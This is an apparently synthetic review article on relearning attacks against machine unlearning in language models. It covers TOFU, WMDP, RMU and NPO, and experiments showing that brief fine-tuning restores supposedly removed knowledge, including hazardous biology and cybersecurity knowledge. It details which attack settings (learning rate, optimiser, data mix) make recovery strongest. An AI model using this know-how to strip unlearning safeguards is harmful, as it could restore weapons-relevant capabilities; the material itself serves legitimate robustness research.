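# Relearning attacks on machine unlearning and the reply that they fall outside the threat model

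## What unlearning promises and what a threat model is

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. The first methods dealt with classifiers, but research has since moved to large language models. These models learn personal details, copyrighted books and hazardous technical material from web text, and retraining them for every deletion would cost far too much. Llama2-7b, a small language model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, reported that about one more GPU-hour was enough to make it lose its knowledge of the Harry Potter novels.

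The way to unlearn that takes little compute is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small, selected body of text. But other people can then fine-tune the unlearned model, and many studies find that this quickly brings back the supposedly lost knowledge. Researchers call this a relearning attack. Some researchers who develop unlearning methods have replied that they never claimed to stop an attacker who can do this. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what they claimed their method would do and which attackers they claimed it would stop.

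### The retrained model as the yardstick

An unlearning problem divides the training data into a forget set, whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should keep its performance. The ideal outcome is the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. This retrained baseline remains the standard of comparison even when it is too expensive to train.

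*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the ideal a precise definition. Training a neural network involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so a training procedure yields a distribution of possible models. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset plus one user's records, then applies a procedure to remove the records' influence. The procedure counts as unlearning if the resulting distribution of models is identical to the one that training without the records would have produced. The user has to trust the procedure, because inspecting the finished weights can't show whether it meets this definition. Two runs on the same data can produce different weights, and two runs on different data can produce the same weights.

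Methods that meet this definition perform exact unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues propose one called SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model per shard and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. On a simple dataset called Purchase, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and the accuracy loss reached 19 points before the researchers found ways to reduce it. Developers also have to set SISA up before training, so they can't use it on a language model that already exists.

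Approximate unlearning settles for coming close to the baseline, and most work on language models is of this kind. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, state its aim as an optimisation problem:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained baseline, $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of output distributions the method can reach.

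The two definitions differ in what they compare as well as in strictness. Bourtoule and colleagues compare whole models, whereas Ren and colleagues compare only their outputs. A model could match the baseline's answers to every prompt while its weights, which fine-tuning acts on, still encode the forget set. Much of the later dispute depends on the distinction between suppressing and removing knowledge. Knowledge is *suppressed* if the model still holds it but does not show it, and *removed* if the weights no longer hold it. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether their designers intended suppression or removal. They add that, on recent evidence, many methods designed for removal may only suppress knowledge.

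### Three purposes and their test beds

People want models to forget for different reasons, and success means something different in each case.

The oldest reason for unlearning is to remove personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand erasure, for example when they withdraw consent. The natural standard here is the retrained baseline, meaning that the model should be indistinguishable from one that never saw the person's data. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable application of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. They also point out that a record is legally either deleted or not, while existing verification techniques give only probabilistic assurance that the knowledge is gone.

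The usual test bed for this purpose is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto standard for language models. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers know exactly where a model's knowledge of them came from. They fine-tune a model on all 200 and then apply an unlearning method to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. They also fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors and use it as the baseline in place of a model retrained from scratch, which would take far more compute.

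Forget quality in TOFU is the p-value of a statistical test. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute a "truth ratio": the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the second model. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference between the two sets of ratios. On the smallest forget set, none of the four methods tested reached even 0.05. The test uses only the models' outputs, so a high score is compatible with either suppression or removal.

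Success is harder to define for copyrighted text. A rights holder objects to the use of the text itself, but a model also learns about a famous book from reviews, encyclopaedias and fan discussions. Eldan and Russinovich tested unlearning on the Harry Potter series, with a forget set of 2.1 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from the novels and a million tokens of synthetic discussion about them. They tested the result with 300 prompts that invite a model to reveal what it knows, and a familiarity score based on the answers fell from 0.290 to 0.007. A few leaks remained. For example, the model still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich noted that someone could learn this kind of information from Wikipedia without reading the books, which is a looser standard than the retrained baseline. They also warned that their prompts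 might miss more adversarial ways of extracting the knowledge, and they released the model so that others could try.

No version of Llama 2 trained without the novels was available for comparison. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) later used ICLM-7B, which was not pretrained on the books, as a stand-in for the retrained baseline. This comparison is rough because separately built models also differ in other ways.

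The remaining purpose is to stop models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Here the developer wants the model to lose an ability, whatever texts it came from. Barez and colleagues call this capability control and argue that it is much harder than removing data, because a model may reconstruct hazardous knowledge from harmless pieces that it keeps. Success depends on whether a malicious user can get useful help from the model. The retrained baseline is a less reliable standard for this, because a model that never saw the forget set could still work out its contents.

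Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the standard test for this purpose, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing truly dangerous questions would have helped malicious users, so the experts asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and an unlearning method should bring accuracy down to about that level without harming the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues argue that a low score makes it likely that the model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. A high score does not prove the model dangerous, they add, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. They held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. One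 model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

### How the methods work

The simplest idea is to run training in reverse. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to raise this probability on the training text. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set $D_F$, by minimising

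$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

But the logarithm has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a toy classifier that the gradient stays roughly the same size even on examples the model has already stopped predicting, so each further step changes the weights by a similar amount. In their experiments, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. A common remedy is to add a second term that trains the model in the normal direction on the retain set.

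Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the fix that Zhang and colleagues propose, compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step on each example by a weight that starts at 1 and fades to 0 as the model stops producing that example. As the parameter $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. It is still in use, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

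Eldan and Russinovich objected to reversed training for a different reason. When Harry introduces himself by name in a passage, penalising the word "Harry" mostly damages the model's grasp of what "my name is" means and does little to its knowledge of the novels. Instead, they estimated what a model ignorant of the novels would have predicted for each word in the books, and fine-tuned on those predictions. To make the estimates, they replaced about 1,500 distinctive expressions with generic ones ("Quidditch" became "Skyball") and marked down any word whose probability rose when they trained a copy of the model further on the books.

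RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. It works on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and leaves the output probabilities to follow. Its loss has two parts. For forget text,

$$L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{updated}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2\right],$$

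where $M_{updated}(t)$ is the activation of the changing model at token $t$ in one chosen layer, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length one that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ is a scaling factor. Minimising this term drives the activations on hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless vector. Li and colleagues report that later layers then struggle to process what they receive. For retain text,

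$$L_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{updated}(t) - M_{frozen}(t) \right\|_2^2\right],$$

which holds the activations near those of the original, frozen model. The full loss is $L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain}$, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Training changes only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget text, and Wikipedia articles as retain text. They left out chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but found that RMU did better when the retain set clearly differed in content from the forget text, so that the model would not relearn the forgotten material from it.

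Their main results are below in per cent correct, with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a check on general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

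Accuracy on MMLU fell only slightly overall, but it fell steeply on the virology and computer-security questions, which are close to the unlearned material. This matters to legitimate users in those fields.

Accounts differ on whether RMU is meant to remove hazardous knowledge or suppress it. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the benchmark, *The WMDP Benchmark*, presented an earlier method called CUT, which RMU replaces in the paper. It contrasted existing safeguards, which teach a model to withhold hazardous knowledge, with unlearning, which was supposed to remove that knowledge from the model altogether. Ren and colleagues, however, list RMU among the methods intended for suppression. The loss function fits their reading better. Training lowers the loss by garbling the model's activations on hazardous text at one layer, and neither term of the loss requires that the information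 leave the weights.

### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the access, knowledge, budget and goal of the attacker that a defence should stop. If it omits any of these, the claim that a method is robust has no definite meaning, because some attackers will always be able to defeat the method and others will not.

Attackers can have different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, they can only type prompts and read replies in a chat window. A programming interface (API) may reveal slightly more. In their main tests, Li and colleagues assume an attacker who also sees the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, while *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives its weaker attacker only text. A fine-tuning service allows more access. Customers upload training examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts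 the result without releasing the weights. Relearning is possible in principle at this level, but *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) notes that it becomes harder if the provider restricts fine-tuning or monitors queries. Attackers have the most access to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They can fine-tune it without limit, read its activations or compress its weights, and no provider can stop them.

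Many papers compress these ranks into two labels, "black-box" for attackers who see only outputs and "white-box" for those who hold the weights. These labels fit fine-tuning badly. *Dual-Space Smoothness* treats relearning as a white-box attack on downloaded parameters, while *FIT to Forget* (2026) classes it as black-box and reserves white-box for quantization, the rounding of weights to lower precision. The disagreement is understandable, since attackers can fine-tune through a service or on their own machines, but the label alone doesn't tell readers which attacker the researchers had in mind. Naming the rank is safer. Li and colleagues did so when they assumed a provider who unlearns just before serving the model, and so placed later fine-tuning outside their threat model.

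Knowledge covers whatever the attacker has at the start, above all how much of the forget set. An attacker who has the entire forget set has little need for the model. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) studies the more interesting case, where the attacker has one part of the forgotten data and wants what was in another, separate part. In its experiments on TOFU and the Harry Potter model, the attacker tries to recover a specific keyword that never appears in the fine-tuning text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several mixtures of attack data on TOFU and found that having the forgotten examples themselves makes an attack strong, while indirect substitutes recover far less. Knowledge also includes what the attacker has besides forgotten data. The attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness*, for example, knows the model's general architecture but has neither the retain set nor any copy of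 the model from before unlearning.

The budget is the number of examples, training steps and attempts available to the attacker, along with the computing time. It also includes the effort of trying different settings, which is easy to overlook. *Distance Is Not Enough* ran its attack with a range of learning rates, optimisers and training lengths, and a defence that survives one setting may fail under another. Without a stated budget, "resists fine-tuning" could refer to ten steps of training or ten thousand.

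The last part of a threat model is the attacker's goal, which depends on the purpose of the unlearning. If the purpose was privacy, an attacker may succeed just by establishing that a person's data was in the training set. An attacker seeking weapons knowledge needs correct, usable answers instead. *FIT to Forget* also considers an attacker who wants to wreck the model rather than recover knowledge, by flooding the developer with deletion requests that force repeated unlearning.

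### How to express what comes back

Suppose an attacker has fine-tuned an unlearned model and its accuracy on the forgotten material has risen. The *recovery fraction* is the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restores:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{relearned accuracy} - \text{unlearned accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{unlearned accuracy}}$$

In an invented example, a model scores 64% on a hazardous-knowledge test, unlearning lowers the score to 27%, and a relearning attack raises it to 58%. The attack has restored 31 of the 37 lost points, so the recovery fraction is 84%. Dividing the relearned accuracy by the original accuracy (58/64) instead gives 91%. Both figures are correct, and studies report one or the other, often using the word "recovered" for both.

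The second figure overstates the attack's success because it counts accuracy that unlearning never removed. In the invented example, the unlearned model had 42% of its original accuracy before any attack, most of it from guessing on a multiple-choice test. The overstatement is larger when the original score was modest. After RMU, for example, Zephyr-7B kept 64% of its original accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions without any attack.

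The recovery fraction becomes erratic when unlearning has barely lowered the score. LLMU, one of the rival methods that Li and colleagues tested, lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by only 4.5 points, from 44.0% to 39.5%, so a chance rise of 2 points would look like a 44% recovery. Some studies, such as *Distance Is Not Enough*, instead report the raw score after the attack. That is harder to misread, but comparing models also requires their original and unlearned scores.

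## How brief fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

A relearning attack is ordinary fine-tuning that starts from an unlearned model. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, by Shengyuan Hu and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the version that later studies build on. It describes two attackers, one who downloads the unlearned model's weights and one who can train the model only through a fine-tuning service. Neither has the original model or the complete forget set. Hu and colleagues argue that the same training would work through a commercial service, but they do not demonstrate this, since all their experiments used open-weight models.

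### The steps of an attack

The attacker starts with questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned model answers badly. The fine-tuning text should be related to these questions but not contain their answers, because otherwise the attack would only show that a model can learn from its training text. The attacker trains the unlearned model on this text with the standard training loss, asks the same questions again, and compares the scores with those of the original and unlearned models.

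Hu and colleagues score an attack differently depending on what the attacker wants. For a name or title, they check whether the exact words appear in the reply. For copyrighted text, they use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording reappears in the same order. For open questions, they ask GPT-4 to rate each answer from 1 to 10.

Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on all of TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn ten authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. When asked to continue a list of his best-known books that began with "Promise by the Seine", the original model correctly added "Le Petit Sultan", while the unlearned model added "Tensor Law". The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model on text that mentioned only one book by each author and did not include "Le Petit Sultan". After 30 steps, the model gave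 that title again.

More fine-tuning did not always bring the knowledge back. After 15 steps the model still answered with an invented title. After 48 steps it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", which resembled the one title discussed in the fine-tuning text.

### Part of the forget set

This attack with part of the forget set recovered titles more than 70% of the time across all ten authors when Hu and colleagues had unlearned the model only lightly. It succeeded less often the longer they had run gradient ascent. They scored strictly, counting "The Whispering Heart" as a failure when the correct title was "The Whisper of Hearts".

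They also tested whether the fine-tuning text gave the titles away. They took a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU and fine-tuned it on the same text, and it named none of the missing books. The unlearned model named them in 20% to 40% of cases in this comparison, depending on how long they trained it. The recovered titles therefore came from information that was still in the unlearned model.

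The Harry Potter experiment followed the same plan. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the novels and on fan discussions, unlearned the material with Eldan and Russinovich's method, and set aside every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The attacker then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a sample of the remaining sentences. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the attacked model answered "Hermione Granger". As with TOFU, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but training for too long could produce wrong answers again, and a later checkpoint answered "Dolores Umbridge". This result is harder to interpret than the TOFU one because Llama 2 would have learned Hermione's name in its original training, and there is no version of the model without that knowledge for comparison.

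Hu and colleagues used strings of common first names to study why fine-tuning on one text can restore another. They planted the pair "Anthony Mark" at various points in the strings, made Llama-2-7b memorise them, and then unlearned them until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned the model on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", it became more likely to produce "Mark" next, although "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the fine-tuning text. This worked better the more often the pair had occurred in the original data. With seven occurrences, 17 steps of fine-tuning brought the pair back in every test, compared with 23% of tests with three occurrences and none with one.

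Their explanation is that the loss functions used in gradient ascent and similar methods lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but do not break the association between one part of a text and another. Once fine-tuning restores the first part, the model can recover the second.

### Related public text

Because an attacker may have none of the forget set, Hu and colleagues also tried text that anyone could find or write. They made Llama-2-7b-chat memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned those paragraphs, and fine-tuned the model on a short essay by GPT-4 with general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. The essay contained nothing from the eight paragraphs. They then gave the model the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages and asked it to continue them.

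After fine-tuning, the model's output overlapped with Rowling's wording much more than the unlearned model's had, most of all when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. The model sometimes completed a sentence word for word and sometimes mixed up fragments from elsewhere in the excerpt. It could not have learned the passages from the essay alone, because when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 2 on the essay, its ROUGE-L score barely changed, going from 0.145 to 0.141.

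For WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the researchers used GPT-4 to write general background paragraphs related to 15 of the questions, and filtered out anything that answered a question directly. They tested the attacked models on 70 questions without the multiple-choice options. Zephyr-7B's answers originally earned an average of 5.92 out of 10. When unlearning trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67 and the attack raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1 and the attack raised it to 5.08. In both cases, the attack restored 83% of the lost score. The scores are GPT-4's ratings of answer quality and don't establish whether the answers would work.

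For RMU, the measured recovery depended heavily on the test. The attack raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% for the original model, a recovery fraction of 83%. But the score for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, a recovery fraction of 9%, and most of those answers just repeated one token. When Hu and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who knew which layer RMU had altered, the written score rose to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%.

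### Text with little connection to the forgotten material

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) needed far less text in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions themselves, one with NPO and one that learned to refuse hazardous questions through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training. They then fine-tuned all three on between 5 and 1,000 examples and tested them on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

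| Method | Before the attack | After 10 examples from the retain set | After 5 examples from the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 (92%) | 62.4 (94%) |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 (66%) | 47.4 (51%) |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 (80%) | 57.3 (81%) |

Fine-tuning on the ten examples lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than 2 percentage points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the biology score for all three methods. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not very different from safety training, which also hides knowledge without erasing it. They reached the same conclusion using prompts and changes to the model's activations, without fine-tuning. NPO was the most robust, but it had lowered the MMLU score by 6 points before any attack, compared with 1 point for RMU.

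Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples "unrelated" in their abstract. The examples do not contain the hazardous material, but they are not random text. They come from the retain set, and the paper describes retain sets as neighbouring information that a model should keep, such as general biology.

Results differ for truly random text. In another test on WMDP, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on gibberish after gradient ascent, and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance, going from 24.7% to 25.1%. General background text in English raised it to 47.8%. Hu and another group of colleagues later built BLUR, a benchmark that sorts fine-tuning text into three levels of relevance to the forgotten topic, and reported that more relevant text brought back more knowledge.

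Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained each model for one pass over its text, but the texts differed in length, so some models received more updates than others. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For the Harry Potter model, "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages about the characters.

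The two findings may differ because they come from different tests. Yoon and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare each model's answers with those of the original model. A model that gradient ascent has reduced to babble could score higher on ROUGE-L just by writing normal sentences again, which would not earn it credit on a multiple-choice test. The result on filler text is therefore weaker evidence that specific knowledge came back than the TOFU result, which counted only exact book titles.

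Later work confirms the main finding about RMU on other material. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, Yi Chen, Hanna Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned RMU models on retain data alone and tested them on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. Zephyr-7B's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 42.4%, compared with 44.6% before unlearning, so it regained about 88% of what it had lost. The larger Qwen2.5-14B rose from 47.9% to 55.2%, compared with 58.3% originally, and regained about 70%.

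### What makes an attack strong or weak

Chen and colleagues also varied the attack itself, one setting at a time, on a Llama model with one billion parameters that had unlearned a tenth of the TOFU authors. They measured recovery with a score called extraction strength. For a question whose correct answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, it is

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k_{\min}}{|y|},$$

where $k_{\min}$ is the smallest number of tokens from the start of the answer that the tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. A score of 1 means the model needs no help, and a score near 0 means the tester has to supply almost the whole answer. They tracked the model's general usefulness with a separate utility score.

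The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, made a large difference. At the lowest rate, the extraction strength of the RMU model rose only from 0.035 to 0.047. It reached 0.461 at twice that rate and 0.611 at four times that rate. At the highest rate it reached only 0.134, because the training damaged the model, whose utility fell from 0.581 to 0.445. An evaluator who tried only the lowest or the highest rate would have concluded that RMU resists relearning.

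Chen and colleagues thought the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered even more. Plain stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, recovered nothing from any model. Adafactor ruined every model. Adagrad raised the RMU model's score to 0.597. However, they ran all the optimisers at a single learning rate, at which AdamW, their usual choice, had already done damage, so the results don't show that any optimiser is harmless in general.

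The number of weights the attacker trains also matters. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains far fewer weights and needs less compute, brought knowledge back faster and more fully than training the entire model did.

In the tests that varied the text, Chen and colleagues recovered the most knowledge by training on the forget set and the retain set together. They recovered little with either set alone or with a paraphrase of the forget set. The amount of training explains part of the difference, because the forget set is small and one pass over it gives the attacker only about 50 updates. It can't explain all of the difference, because a pass over the retain set takes nearly as long as a pass over both sets and still recovered little.

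The same comparison on a three-billion-parameter Llama model limits how far Łucki and colleagues' result can be generalized to other models. Averaged over forget sets of three sizes, fine-tuning on retain data alone raised the RMU model's extraction strength only from 0.054 to 0.123. Adding the forget set raised it to 0.755. A test with retain data alone would therefore have made this model look fairly robust. On the one-billion-parameter model, retain data alone had raised the score from 0.105 to 0.412.

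Longer training weakened every unlearning method. The table shows extraction strength after repeated passes over the forget and retain data, with the retrained baseline for comparison.

| Passes over the attack data | Retrained baseline | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.200 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
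| 10 | 0.365 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

RMU had the lowest score before the attack and the highest at every point after it. How well a method hides knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists fine-tuning. The retrained baseline also improves, because the attack data include the forgotten answers. It therefore takes further tests to separate what a model regains from what it newly learns.

When fine-tuning fails to bring the knowledge back, the unlearning method is not necessarily robust. The attack may be too weak, or so aggressive that it ruins the model, or the unlearning may have ruined the model already. For example, gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing on both the cybersecurity questions and MMLU, and the model was still guessing after fine-tuning on retain data. But a model ruined by unlearning can also recover. On TOFU, gradient ascent reduced the small Llama model's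 utility to zero, and the same kind of fine-tuning restored both its utility and a good deal of the forgotten material.

A score may also fail to rise after fine-tuning because it had barely fallen. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved them about as far as their own unlearning method did. The noise lowered the cybersecurity score only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fine-tuning did not raise it. They call the robustness in such a case "vacuous".

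They included this test because Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that resistance to relearning is linked to the distance between the original and the unlearned weights. Chen and colleagues argue that which weights moved matters more than how far. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ contains the factor $x_j$, the activation on input channel $j$. If the fine-tuning text produces almost no activation on that channel, training barely changes the weight. A change to weights that only the forgotten material uses should therefore survive fine-tuning on other text. It becomes vulnerable once the attacker has examples of the forgotten material, because they activate those channels again.

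Their forget-retain alignment gap turns this into a number. They score each weight by how much more the forget set uses it than the retain set does, and also the other way round:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $x_j^{f}$ and $x_j^{r}$ are the typical sizes of the activation on forget and retain text, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the gap is

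$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

It is high when the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set and miss those that matter for the retain set.

Across 30 unlearned models, this measure predicted the rise in extraction strength under the strongest attack much better than distance did. Its rank correlation with the rise was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Six of the models came from a pruning method that Chen and colleagues had designed around the same idea, but without them the correlation was still −0.74. However, the measure does little to show which of RMU, NPO and gradient ascent is the most fragile, because all three spread small changes over many weights and score near zero. The experiments also used a single random seed.

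### Why so little training is enough

Three other explanations concern the form of the text, the directions in which unlearning shifts the activations, and the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights.

*Shared syntax.* Yoon and colleagues think that the form of the fine-tuning text matters more than its topic. They tested this on TOFU with questions that ask for a forgotten author's full name, for example the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, for instance where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for full names in the same format, but of authors the model had never unlearned. They measured similarity of form with the edit distance $d$, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another:

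$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods tested, fine-tuning on the same-format questions restored more names than fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-format questions brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, however long the fine-tuning lasted. This is striking because the questions about the same authors contain the names that the model is supposed to produce. Fine-tuning repeatedly on text containing "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" did not help the model give that name when asked for it.

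To find out why, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into its stock phrase ("The full name of the fictitious author born in…") and the name, and compared the model's loss on the two parts. During unlearning, the loss grew faster on the stock phrase than on the name. The main effect of gradient ascent was to destroy the model's ability to begin the answer. Any text that restores this ability lets the model produce the name, much as it produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

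They then tested this account by having GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many different forms before unlearning, so that no single phrase could absorb most of the change. The losses on the phrase and the name grew at about the same rate. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on same-format questions no longer recovered any names. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the supposed cause changed the outcome.

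It is less certain how far the explanation applies beyond TOFU, whose questions follow unusually rigid templates. In the BLUR data, the average similarity between the fine-tuning text and the target questions varies only from 0.18 to 0.23, a range too narrow to test the idea well. Two results from Hu and colleagues also suggest that form is not the main cause in every setting. On WMDP, background text in German raised accuracy from 24.7% to 43.8%, nearly as much as the English version, although it shares little surface form with English questions. In the experiment on first names, lists of women's names, which have much the same form as the forgotten strings, restored the pair only 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it 9% of the time, no better than gibberish, while English text with the same ending restored it 100% of the time. Form and content both seem to contribute,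 in proportions that depend on the material.

*Dominant components.* Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look inside the model instead. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. For each direction $v_k$ they measured how much of the change made by unlearning the attack had undone:

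$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle},$$

where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. A value of 1 means that the attack fully reversed the change in that direction.

Unlearning had changed the activations mostly along the dominant directions, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of what had happened along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues derive this pattern from an approximate theory in which, after $T$ steps of fine-tuning,

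$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

with $\sigma_k^2$ the variance along direction $k$ and $c$ a positive constant. Suppose that an attack has run long enough to reverse 95% of the change along one direction. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives a reversal of only 3%. The derivation assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, and that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget text.

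Their most direct evidence comes from changing which directions an unlearning method can use. They removed a fixed number of directions from the loss calculation, so that unlearning had to work mainly through the others. Then they fine-tuned each model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the remaining 20%. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after the attack was 31.6% when they had removed the 32 most dominant directions, 36.9% when they had removed 32 less dominant ones, and 37.6% when they had removed 32 at random. On biology, with 8 directions removed, the corresponding figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%.

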